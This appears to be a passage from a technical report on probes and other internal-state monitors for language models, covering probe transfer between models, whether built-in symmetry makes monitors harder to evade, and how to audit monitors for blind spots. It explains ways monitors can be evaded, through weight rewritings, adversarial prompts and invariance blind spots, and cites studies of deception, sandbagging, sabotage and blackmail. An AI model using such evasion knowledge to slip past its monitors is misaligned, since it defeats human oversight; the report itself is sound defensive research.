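Aligning only the visible part of the hidden state doesn't make a probe from the bank more accurate than aligning the whole state. Ridge regression fits each output separately, so a developer who predicts the whole old hidden state and then applies the probe would get the same score, as long as the penalty is the same. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, the two methods gave the same results for probes in the bank, such as 0.938 for toxicity on Mistral in one test.

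The methods differ when a developer wants to transfer a probe that is not in the bank. Lee and Kondor measure how much of such a probe the bank covers by its in-span fraction:

$$\mathrm{ISF}=\frac{\lVert V^\top w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

It is 1 if the probe's weights $w$ are a combination of those in the bank and 0 if they are at right angles to all of them. Here are the results on Mistral for three concepts outside a bank of eight:

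| Concept | In-span fraction | AUROC, visible part only | AUROC, full hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Harmful content | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Lee and Kondor see the lower scores as an advantage, because full alignment does not show when a concept lies outside the bank. They define the silent-failure rate as the share of concepts that have an in-span fraction below 0.05 but whose probes still reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models under full alignment. Of 21 concepts, five met these criteria with the full bank of 11 probes, and eight did with a bank of five. For concepts that passed the coverage check, using only the visible part lowered AUROC by 0.01–0.03 with the full bank and 0.04–0.07 with the smaller one.

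The term "silent failure" is misleading, because the measure counts monitors that work. Lee and Kondor's point is that a developer without labels wouldn't know they work, but rejecting them discards good monitors. The measure also misses the worst real failure in their results. The jailbreaking probe scored only 0.669 on Mistral, even though its in-span fraction is 1 because it is in the bank. When Lee and Kondor removed that probe from the bank and used only the part of it in the span of the other ten, the score rose to 0.922.

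They also report that when the monitor uses only the visible part of the probe, the in-span fraction correlates with AUROC on the new model, at 0.74–0.80 over 18 concepts. In this case, a low fraction means that the method has deleted most of the probe. With full alignment, the in-span fraction did not reliably predict how much AUROC a probe lost in the transfer.

The in-span fraction also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the bank contains one probe with weights (1, 0), and the new probe has weights (1, 1). The in-span fraction is 1/2. If an engineer doubles the second coordinate of every hidden state, the equivalent weights of the new probe are (1, 0.5), and the fraction becomes 1/1.25 = 0.8, although both probes give every text the same score as before. Rotations leave the fraction unchanged, but the general affine changes on which Lee and Kondor base their theory can change it.

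A developer can check a transferred probe more directly, without labels, by comparing its scores on the new model with the old probe's scores on the old model for the same texts. If the scores disagree on texts that the developer kept out of the alignment, the transfer has failed for that probe, whether or not that probe was in the bank. Agreement only shows that the new monitor copies the old one, including its mistakes.

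### What each approach needs from the new model

The approaches require different data from the new model:

| Approach | Labelled examples from the new model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | none | access to attention maps whenever the monitor runs |
| Aligned probes | none | about 20,000 unlabelled texts, run through both models |
| ACT-ViT with a new adapter | about 1,000 in one test | a network already trained on other models |
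| New probe | hundreds | none |

Alignment needs many texts, and they have to include examples of what the probe detects. Lee and Kondor transferred probes from Qwen-7B to Qwen-3B with different amounts of text. The average AUROC was 0.734 with 100 texts, 0.755 with 5,000 and 0.843 with 20,000. When they used only film reviews, the sentiment probe reached 0.966 but the jailbreaking probe only 0.523. The examples don't need labels, but they may be hard to find if the problem is new or rare. LEMON does not have this requirement, but it needs labelled responses from at least one other model.

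No experiment has compared LEMON with aligned probes on the same task. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't align their hidden states, and Lee and Kondor didn't test monitors on attention maps. The available results therefore don't show whether built-in symmetry or alignment transfers better.

A simple alternative to both approaches is available when a label describes the text itself. The developer can run the old labelled texts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states, with no new labels. For toxicity on Mistral, a new probe trained on 500 labelled texts reached 0.912, close to the aligned probe's 0.926. For sentiment, the new probe reached 0.975 and the aligned probe 0.972. The developer could do the same with RAGTruth, where a label depends only on the response and the supplied text, though the new model would then process another model's response instead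 of generating its own. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't include this alternative.

Labels that describe what a particular model did don't carry over to a new model, and there is little evidence about zero-shot transfer in such cases. Some comes from LEMON's jailbreak test, and some from an experiment by Lee and Kondor in which the new model wrote eight responses to each prompt and the transferred probes picked the one that looked safest. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of harmless requests rose from at most 0.5% to 5–6%.

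## Whether built-in symmetry makes a monitor harder to evade

A monitor can start missing harmful behaviour because someone rewrote the model's weights without changing its outputs, or because the input or the model's behaviour changed. Invariance fully protects a monitor against the rewritings it covers, but gives no general protection against other changes.

### Rewriting a model and changing its input

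A rewriting can disable anything tied to numbered coordinates. Sweeney tested this with an adapter, a small set of weight changes that fine-tuning adds to a model. With the adapter, the model classified the sentiment of short texts with an accuracy of 0.945. Sweeney then applied a known signed permutation to the residual stream, which reordered its coordinates and flipped some of their signs. Adjusting the adapter's weights for both changes gave an accuracy of 0.944. Adjusting them only for the new order gave 0.523, about the same as without the adapter. A linear probe on the same coordinates would fail for the same reason.

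Nobody can lower an invariant monitor's score by applying a rewriting $g$ from its symmetry group, because $m(g\cdot h)=m(h)$. But rewriting a model requires access to its weights, so a user who only sends prompts can't do it. An operator can also detect any change to the weight file by comparing its checksum with the original's.

A different prompt usually moves the hidden state to a different orbit, and invariance says nothing about how scores on two orbits should compare. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, make a related point about image classifiers that also applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor is invariant to a rotation $T$, and a small change $\delta$ makes it miss a harmful state $h$. Then

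$$m(Th+T\delta)=m(T(h+\delta))=m(h+\delta)$$

so $T\delta$, which has the same length as $\delta$, makes the monitor miss the rotated state $Th$. The monitor is exactly as vulnerable on the rotated copy as on the original. More generally, monitors that read internal states can become less reliable when someone optimizes against them.

### A secret rotation leaves the decisions unchanged

For the most common probes, rotating the residual stream with a secret matrix $Q$ and retraining the probe on the rotated states adds no protection against changed inputs. It does hide the new probe's direction from anyone who doesn't know $Q$.

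Take logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Training minimizes

$$J(w,b)=\sum_i \mathrm{loss}(y_i,\;w\cdot h_i+b)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda>0$$

In the secret basis, each hidden state $h_i$ becomes $Qh_i$. We can write any weights in that basis as $Qw$ for some $w$. Because $Q$ is orthogonal,

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh_i)=w\cdot h_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert Qw\rVert=\lVert w\rVert$$

The penalized loss of $Qw$ in the secret basis therefore equals the penalized loss of $w$ in the original one. If $w^*$ minimizes this loss in the original basis, $Qw^*$ minimizes it in the secret basis, and the penalty makes each minimizer unique. For any new text, the retrained probe computes $(Qw^*)\cdot(Qh)+b^*=w^*\cdot h+b^*$, the same score as before.

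The rotation doesn't change the model's outputs either, so every prompt gets the same answer and the same score. A prompt that evades the original probe also evades the secret one, and an attacker can find it without knowing $Q$.

The result also holds for difference in means and LDA, but not for an L1 probe. Any benefit there would come from using a different classifier, which the operator could also get by changing the training data.

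### How ignoring too much creates blind spots

The main argument against invariance is that an invariant monitor must give the same score to every input on an orbit, even if some are harmful and others aren't. Such mixed orbits may be so rare in ordinary text that they hardly affect the monitor's measured accuracy, but someone trying to evade it can look for unusual text that falls on them.

States that nearly share an orbit are also a problem. Suppose a monitor correctly flags the state $h$ and correctly passes the state $k$. If it is invariant, it also passes every $g\cdot k$, so the shortest change to $h$ that removes the warning has a length of at most

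$$\min_{g}\lVert h-g\cdot k\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h-k\rVert$$

For example, suppose the state $h=(5,0)$ is harmful and $k=(0,4)$ is harmless. They are 6.4 apart. A monitor that ignores the order of the coordinates and passes $k$ must also pass $(4,0)$, which is 1 away from $h$.

The inequality limits how robust the best possible monitor can be. Real monitors may fall far short of the limit, so an invariant monitor could still be more robust in practice. Prompts also can't produce every hidden state, so a nearby harmless state may be one that no harmful prompt can reach.

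A monitor can respect an exact symmetry without having this blind spot. If it also takes a description of each neuron as input, it can distinguish (5, 0) from (0, 4) while still ignoring how the neurons are numbered.

Layer order isn't an exact symmetry, so ignoring it is riskier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for manipulated inputs that reconstructs an intermediate layer's state from the last layer's and treats a large mismatch as a warning. A monitor that receives the layers as an unlabelled set can't make this comparison, because nothing in its input identifies which layer each state came from.

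### What image classifiers learn to ignore

Researchers have studied excessive invariance mostly in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of failure: excessive sensitivity, where altering an image changes the classifier's label but would not change a person's, and excessive invariance, where the alteration would change a person's label but does not change the classifier's.

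To look for the second failure, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, in which each final internal vector corresponds to exactly one image. The network classifies images using only part of this vector, the scores for 1,000 kinds of object. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18.

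They also tested how training produces such blind spots. They gave each handwritten digit a background texture that revealed its class, and a standard network learned to classify the training images without error. When they paired digits and textures at random, its error rate rose to 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, because the network relied on the texture and largely ignored the digit. A new training objective, which discourages the network from leaving class information in the unused part of the vector, reduced the invertible network's error from 73.7% to 60.0%.

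Nobody had built these invariances into the networks, so a monitor without built-in symmetry can also have blind spots. A fair test has to check both kinds of monitor for them.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers built to be insensitive to small changes. One was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on handwritten digits even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed 100 digits within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked people to label the results. The classifier still gave the original label for 96% of the images, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%.

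The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the right answer. Classifiers without this protection did better on images whose right answer had changed. When Tramèr and colleagues used a method that changes only a few pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the images that had become a different digit, while five networks trained or designed to be robust agreed on 27–58%.

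A designer could make the same mistake by training a monitor to ignore all sufficiently small changes in the hidden state. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgments is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They had some success with the narrower approach of training on small rotations and shifts that don't change which digit an image shows. This made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

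### Shift and rotation invariance under attack

Built-in invariance can also make a classifier too sensitive. Singla, Ge and colleagues show this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) with two images of $d$ pixels. Both have a grey background of zeros and a single dot in the same place, but the dot is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. The images are 2 apart, and an ordinary linear classifier can use that whole distance as its margin.

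A linear classifier that ignores circular shifts has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum. With weights of $1/\sqrt d$, the images score $1/\sqrt d$ and $-1/\sqrt d$, and the margin is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}-\Big(-\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big)=\frac{2}{\sqrt d}$$

For 4,096 pixels, this is only 0.03. Changing every pixel very slightly in the same direction is then enough to change the verdict.

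The margin is this small because of the rule the network learns. Shift invariance alone doesn't require it, since even the closest shifted copies of the two images are $\sqrt2$ apart. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a very wide convolutional network learns the linear rule, and the network they trained was about as fragile as this predicts.

They then varied how invariant a handwritten-digit network was to shifts by changing how far its input wraps around at the edges. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks were generally easier to fool. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated architectures because the networks were otherwise the same.

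The effect reversed on some artificial data. Singla and colleagues measured the average length of the change needed to alter a verdict, with 50 patterns in each class:

| What distinguishes the classes | Ordinary network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Frequencies of waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so ignoring shifts discards no information that distinguishes the classes. Shift invariance more than doubled robustness for the waves but reduced it by about 70% for the random patterns.

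Kamath and colleagues studied rotations by training networks on photographs turned by up to 180° in either direction. Some networks also received adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes chosen to cause errors. The attack in the last column can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range:

| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, rotated images | Accuracy under attack |
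|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| With rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then both with gradually increasing difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points and accuracy on the original images by 25. If the network also correctly classifies the original versions of nearly all the images it gets right under attack, about 56% of its correct answers survived the attack before adding rotations and 60% afterward. The table therefore shows a general loss of accuracy more than a specific loss of robustness.

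Another of their measurements gives stronger evidence of a trade-off. In networks without adversarial training, the average change needed to alter a verdict shrank as the range of rotations in training grew. This happened in both ordinary convolutional networks and rotation-equivariant ones.

### Evidence that equivariance can help

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report the opposite result for a network whose layers are all equivariant to quarter turns. Without adversarial training, it was 52.4% accurate when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary convolutional network with adversarial training. At a limit of 0.05, the figures were 37.8% and 42.1%.

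These scores are surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training. The ordinary network in the table above scored only 0.05% at almost the same limit, though the comparison is rough because the architectures and attack settings differ. Wang, Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets and common attacks, so other researchers should repeat the test with a wider range of attacks before relying on the result.

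Their other results are mixed. On images already damaged by noise, blur or other corruption, an ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy under attacks limited to 0.01. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 13.6%, but adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 3.0%. Their theory also supports only a limited claim, since they acknowledge in the proof that equivariance doesn't constrain how the network responds to changes that move an input out of its orbit.

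The evidence is mixed even for the transformations that a network was built to handle. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) measured the correlation between the success of attacks and the size of an image's rotation. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.28 for an ordinary network and 0.12 and 0.18 for two rotation-equivariant ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had the lower correlation, at 0.07 compared with 0.33 for the equivariant one.

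*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) argues that the usual measures of distance are unsuitable for tasks with symmetries. It proposes distances that treat transformed copies of an input as the same, and shows that equivariant models make robustness easier to prove under these distances. For a monitor, a guarantee that covered one state would also cover every renumbering of that state, but someone would still have to prove how large a change beyond renumbering the monitor tolerates.

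Two papers from 2026 suggest that training for invariance has similar limits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) took images that an attack had caused a network to misclassify and applied the random changes used in the network's training. About 95% kept the wrong label. About 86% of images from a different attack, designed not to fool other networks, returned to the correct label. A network trained to ignore harmless changes can therefore keep the wrong label an attack produced, as well as a correct one.

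*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained networks to solve problems on graphs and penalized them for changing their answers after irrelevant edits. In one architecture, these changes fell from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. Accuracy on unedited graphs remained almost perfect. But the networks also became less likely to respond when a piece added to the graph did change the correct answer.

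The image and graph results support choosing invariances narrowly. They don't show how large the effect would be for a monitor, because an attacker can choose an image's pixels directly but can influence a model's hidden states only through its input.

### A fair comparison of monitors

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on jailbreaks that all used one fixed suffix, which they didn't adapt to LEMON. LEMON's lead over other monitors therefore shows only that it was better at predicting which requests would succeed, not whether symmetry makes evasion harder. The typos in David and colleagues' experiments were accidental, so those results don't measure deliberate evasion either.

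A developer could test whether built-in symmetry makes a monitor harder to evade through controlled red-teaming, in which authorized testers try to make a monitor fail. They could compare LEMON with the version that has an ordinary update, since both use the same graphs and training procedure. A third monitor should have the ordinary update but train on randomly renumbered heads, to separate the effect of invariance from that of the architecture. Testing LEMON's mixing and per-cell versions would show whether ignoring more reorderings affects how easy the monitor is to evade.

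All the monitors should train on labelled responses from the same language model that the testers will use, because the ordinary monitor starts close to chance on a new model and so has little accuracy to lose. Before the test, the developer should set each monitor's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and check that the monitors catch similar shares of harmful requests. The developer could then renumber the model's attention heads to confirm that the invariant monitors keep their scores and to measure how much the ordinary one loses.

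The testers should have the same access to each monitor and the same number of attempts to evade it. People who don't know the monitors' scores should judge whether the model's response to each changed prompt is still harmful. Otherwise, the test would count a monitor as evaded when the change had made the request harmless, the labelling mistake that Tramèr and colleagues exposed.

The main result would be the share of harmful requests that each monitor still catches after a given number of attempts. A standard test needs about 290 independent requests per monitor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%. The developer should also repeat the experiment with several language models and training seeds, because one monitor might do better by luck.

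If the invariant monitor and the one trained on renumbered heads are both harder to evade than the ordinary monitor, the benefit comes from invariance and doesn't require a special architecture. If monitors that ignore more reorderings also miss more, the blind spots found in image classifiers probably affect monitors too.

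## Testing a finished monitor for the symmetries it claims and the signals it lost

A monitor's code can fail to implement the invariance in its design, and the monitor can also be invariant to more changes than its designer intended. A developer can check for both problems with four tests, starting with the easiest to run. If the monitor fails an early test, the developer should repair it before running the later ones.

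### Rewrite the model's weights

The developer applies a random exact symmetry to the language model's weights, confirms that the logits haven't changed, and compares the monitor's scores on the same texts before and after. The monitor passes if its scores change only by rounding error and no text crosses the warning threshold. The developer can measure the rounding error by running the original model twice with different batch sizes. A monitor that depends on the numbering fails clearly, with large changes in many scores.

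The rewriting has to include every exact symmetry that holds at the point where the monitor reads the model. For example, a monitor that takes each residual coordinate's maximum over several layers and then sums these maxima would pass a test that only reorders the coordinates but fail one that also flips their signs.

An ordinary linear probe is a useful control because it should fail on the rewritten model, then work again once the developer reorders its weights and flips their signs to match. Sweeney shows that when the signs are random, reordering the weights without flipping their signs gives them an expected cosine of zero with the correct weights. Sweeney also tested a method that lists the ten residual coordinates most responsible for an output. In four language models, none of the ten original coordinate numbers was still on the list after the rewriting, but all ten matched once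 Sweeney translated them to account for the reordering.

Shuffling the saved activations is quicker than rewriting the weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* points out that each layer's activations can be reordered independently, whereas each weight matrix connects two layers and has to match the order of neurons in both. But shuffling saved activations misses errors in the code that collects them. If that code keeps only the first 1,000 neurons of each layer, shuffling those 1,000 won't reveal that which neurons are kept depends on how they are numbered.

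### Shuffle what the monitor reads

The developer next shuffles the heads, layers or tokens in the monitor's saved input. The monitor's scores should stay the same if it is supposed to ignore their order, and its accuracy should fall if it is supposed to use that order.

Reordering neurons within a layer should leave HiddenProbe's prediction unchanged, while exchanging two layers should generally change it. Comparing predictions before and after such changes can also reveal invariances that nobody claimed. For example, the mixing version of LEMON is invariant to every reordering of the layers.

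A fall in accuracy on shuffled inputs can exaggerate how much the order matters, because the monitor wasn't trained on such inputs. The developer should also retrain the monitor on shuffled inputs, with a new random order for each text, because a flexible monitor could learn a fixed one. Any fall in accuracy that remains after retraining estimates how much the order helps.

Shuffling tokens within small blocks, such as blocks of eight, and then within larger ones shows over what distance order matters. The first token should stay in place because it often has unusual activations, and moving it could lower accuracy for an unrelated reason.

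Removing the part of a monitor that uses token order gives similar evidence. Bar-Shalom and colleagues removed the small transformer that LEMON uses to compare tokens in order. The per-cell version's average AUROC on new models fell from 0.694 to 0.689, and the mixing version's rose from 0.678 to 0.680. The transformer therefore adds almost nothing to LEMON's detection of unsupported statements, although the graph still records which tokens came earlier. The result might differ for prompt injections, where the source and order of the text matter more.

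### Train an unrestricted twin

To test whether invariance discards useful signal, the developer trains a second monitor on the same data, with the same features and training procedure, but lets it treat each position differently. The developer then compares the two monitors on the original model and on held-out models. The invariant monitor passes if it does about as well as the second monitor on the original model and better on the held-out models. If the second monitor does better on the original model, the gap is an estimate of how much useful signal the invariant monitor discarded.

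*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. An ordinary network classified 78.1% of the shapes correctly in their usual orientation, but only 16.9% after random rotations. A rotation-invariant network scored 60.1% in both cases. Invariance therefore lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the original data and raised it by 43 on the rotated data.

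Lawrence and colleagues also propose two tests that take less compute. One trains a classifier to distinguish original data from randomly transformed copies. On ModelNet40, the classifier was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is of little use for a monitor of one frozen model, because the model's numbering never changes, so a classifier should easily recognize a renumbered copy.

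The other test, which is more useful here, checks whether an input's position on its orbit helps predict the label. On ModelNet40, a classifier that received only a shape's orientation identified the category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotations. In the molecule dataset QM9, the orientations were even easier to recognize (98.3%) but barely helped predict the molecules' properties. Invariance usually helped there, or at least did little harm.

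The developer of a monitor that ignores the order of neurons could record which neuron is most active, which is second, and so on, without the activation values. If a classifier can use these rankings to predict which texts are harmful, the monitor's invariance may be discarding a useful signal.

The invariant monitor may have lost a useful signal even if its unrestricted twin performs about as well. The twin has more to learn, so a shortage of training data can hide its advantage. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison with different amounts of data. If the twin's lead grows with more data, the twin is probably using a signal that the invariant monitor cannot use. A third monitor that can use the layer order but not the head order, or the reverse, would help locate the signal.

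Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LEMON with an otherwise identical version that uses the ordinary update, but only on held-out models, so their results don't show whether invariance reduces performance on a familiar model. LEMON's second output, which keeps one number per head, might make up for any such loss. The invariant output still worked about as well on new models when the second output received up to three-quarters of the weight in training. A developer could therefore use the invariant output at first and switch to the second once labelled examples are available.

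### Break down the results by type of misbehaviour

A monitor can lose a rare signal with almost no effect on its average score. If all types of misbehaviour share the same harmless examples, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of bad cases that belong to type $k$. If a type makes up 2% of bad cases and its AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the overall AUROC falls by only 0.009.

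LEMON's results on Mistral-7B show how an average can mislead. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of writing task:

| Task | Token probability | LEMON, per-cell |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.711 | 0.641 |
| Answers to questions | 0.668 | 0.806 |
| Business descriptions | 0.648 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.676 | 0.685 |

LEMON has the higher average but does worse on two of the three tasks. A developer who needed a monitor for summaries and looked only at the average would choose the wrong one.

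To compare monitors by type of misbehaviour, a developer needs a list of types. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* defines 18 indicators of behaviours such as strategic deception, sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and self-preservation, and trains a linear probe for each. The invariant monitor passes if, at the same false-alarm rate, it catches about as many cases of each type as its twin. With 18 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about one would look significant by chance, so the developer should confirm any surprising loss on new examples.

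Rare types also need enough examples. If a monitor catches all 20 cases of one type, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes about 60 cases without a miss.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has two monitors that read attention maps. One ignores the order of heads within each layer, and the other is identical except that it can use this order. The developer trains both on responses from one model, then tests them on 2,000 new responses from that model. Of these new responses, 380 contain fabricated claims and 20 contain sabotaged code.

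| Test on the original model | Invariant monitor | Unrestricted twin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score change after renumbering heads | 0.00001 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| AUROC after retraining with shuffled layers | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, fabricated claims | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, sabotaged code | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Sabotage caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The invariant monitor passes the rewriting test, and both monitors benefit from the layer order. However, the invariant monitor has almost completely lost the sabotage signal, scoring 0.52 where the other monitor scores 0.93. Sabotage makes up only 5% of the bad cases, yet it accounts for 0.05 × (0.93 − 0.52) = 0.02 of the small overall gap of 0.03.

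Twenty cases is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. The twin caught 12 cases that the invariant monitor missed, and the invariant monitor caught none that the twin missed. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. A few specific heads may respond to sabotage. If so, the developer could give the monitor a description of each head and repeat the audit.

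The developer then tests both monitors on 1,000 responses from each of five new models:

| New model | Invariant monitor | Unrestricted twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.66 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.58 | +0.22 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The average difference $\bar d$ is 0.092. Suppose the choice of prompts gives each difference a standard error of 0.015. The average then has a standard error of 0.015/√5, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.079–0.105. This interval applies only to these five models. To estimate the average benefit on new models in general, the developer has to treat each model as a single observation:

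$$\bar d\;\pm\;t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt M}=0.092\pm2.78\times\frac{0.108}{\sqrt5}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $s$ is the standard deviation of their differences, and $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. The interval is now −0.042 to 0.226, so the five models don't establish that invariance helps on average. More prompts would barely narrow it. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 21 models if their results varied as much as these.

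A developer using the monitor on one new model faces even more uncertainty, because that model may differ from the average. Replacing $s/\sqrt M$ with $s\sqrt{1+1/M}$ gives a range of −0.24 to 0.42 for that model.

The same calculation for LEMON's real lead over its twin gives a 95% range of −0.03 to 0.25 on one further model. Treating the three model families rather than the six models as the observations widens the confidence interval for the average lead from 0.05–0.16 to 0.04–0.18. These calculations assume that the tested models are a random sample of those the developer cares about, which is rarely true.

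The monitor's settings must also be chosen without using the held-out models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose LEMON's settings using validation data from the training models only.

### Does the monitor read the topic or the conduct?

A monitor can pass all these tests by recognizing topics that often accompany misbehaviour. The topic is a property of the text, so exact symmetries don't remove it, and a monitor may recognize it equally well in a new model.

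*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) investigates whether probes can identify harmful text or actions before a model produces them. It tests three methods, each on a different model family.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given the unsafe beginning of a response, and probes were trained on the last token of that beginning. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another did no better than the baseline in five of six combinations.

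A probe can reach an AUROC near 0.8 by recognizing only a prompt's domain, without detecting what the model will do. Suppose a model continues unsafely in 80% of cases in one domain, 50% in another and 20% in a third, with equally many prompts in each. This probe would reach an AUROC of 0.77 overall but exactly 0.5 within each domain. Developers should therefore report results within domains as well.

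With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Fomin and colleagues used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its base model. The score along that direction never crossed the warning threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response. A monitor can therefore detect that someone has changed a model without being able to predict what the model will do next.

Some monitors are meant to detect the situation a model is in. McKenzie and colleagues built their probes to detect high-stakes conversations, and the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. Detecting the situation becomes a problem when a developer claims that the monitor predicts the model's conduct.

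Several controls can show whether a monitor detects conduct or only topic. One is to keep related examples together when splitting the data. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models steer advice towards their own opinions, keeps every version of a question in either the training set or the test set. It also trains probes on four domains and tests them on a fifth.

Testing a probe on a new domain can reveal large failures. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probes in six models had nearly perfect AUROC within each domain. Transfer between finance and medicine gave 0.80–0.96 at the final layer, but transfer to or from transport gave only 0.52–0.74.

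Good transfer between domains isn't conclusive either, because the domains can share a prompt format. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for lie-detection probes in all six transfers between geography, science and history, but acknowledges that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the prompts. The developer should therefore change the prompt format as well as the topic when testing transfer.

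A classifier that reads only the text shows how well the wording alone predicts the labels. In the LessWrong post *probing for calibrated rare action*, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90, well above the 0.75 limit the author had set in advance for rejecting the dataset. Many of the labels could be predicted from words such as "hex" and "ascii". The probe on internal states reached only 0.83 on email tasks.

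Rewriting the texts can remove some of these clues. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests probes that distinguish moral questions about rules from those about consequences. Two classifiers based on word frequencies scored perfectly on the original questions but only 0.500 and 0.438 on rewritten ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe on internal states scored 0.594 on the rewritten questions, so it may have learned something beyond the original wording, but a simple keyword search did better, at 0.750.

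If several models have answered the same prompts, the developer can control for the text. LEMON's jailbreak test allows this because it used the same requests for all six models. The developer could take requests that succeeded on one model but failed on another, and check how often the monitor ranks the request higher on the model where it succeeded. These ranks should be relative to the monitor's other scores on the same model, since some models are easier to jailbreak overall. A classifier that reads only the text would rank each request the same on both models, so it would do no better than chance.

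As a further control, Fomin and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B two prompts for a scenario where it could commit blackmail. The prompts began identically and differed only later. Measured along emotion-related directions, the model's hidden states were indistinguishable until the prompts first differed, so no probe reading them before that point could have predicted a difference in behaviour.

They also pushed the hidden states along the emotion directions to change the model's behaviour, then repeated this with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. The results for the unrelated directions weakened the evidence that the effect was specific to emotion. A developer can apply the same control to a monitor by checking whether probes for unrelated concepts predict misbehaviour equally well.
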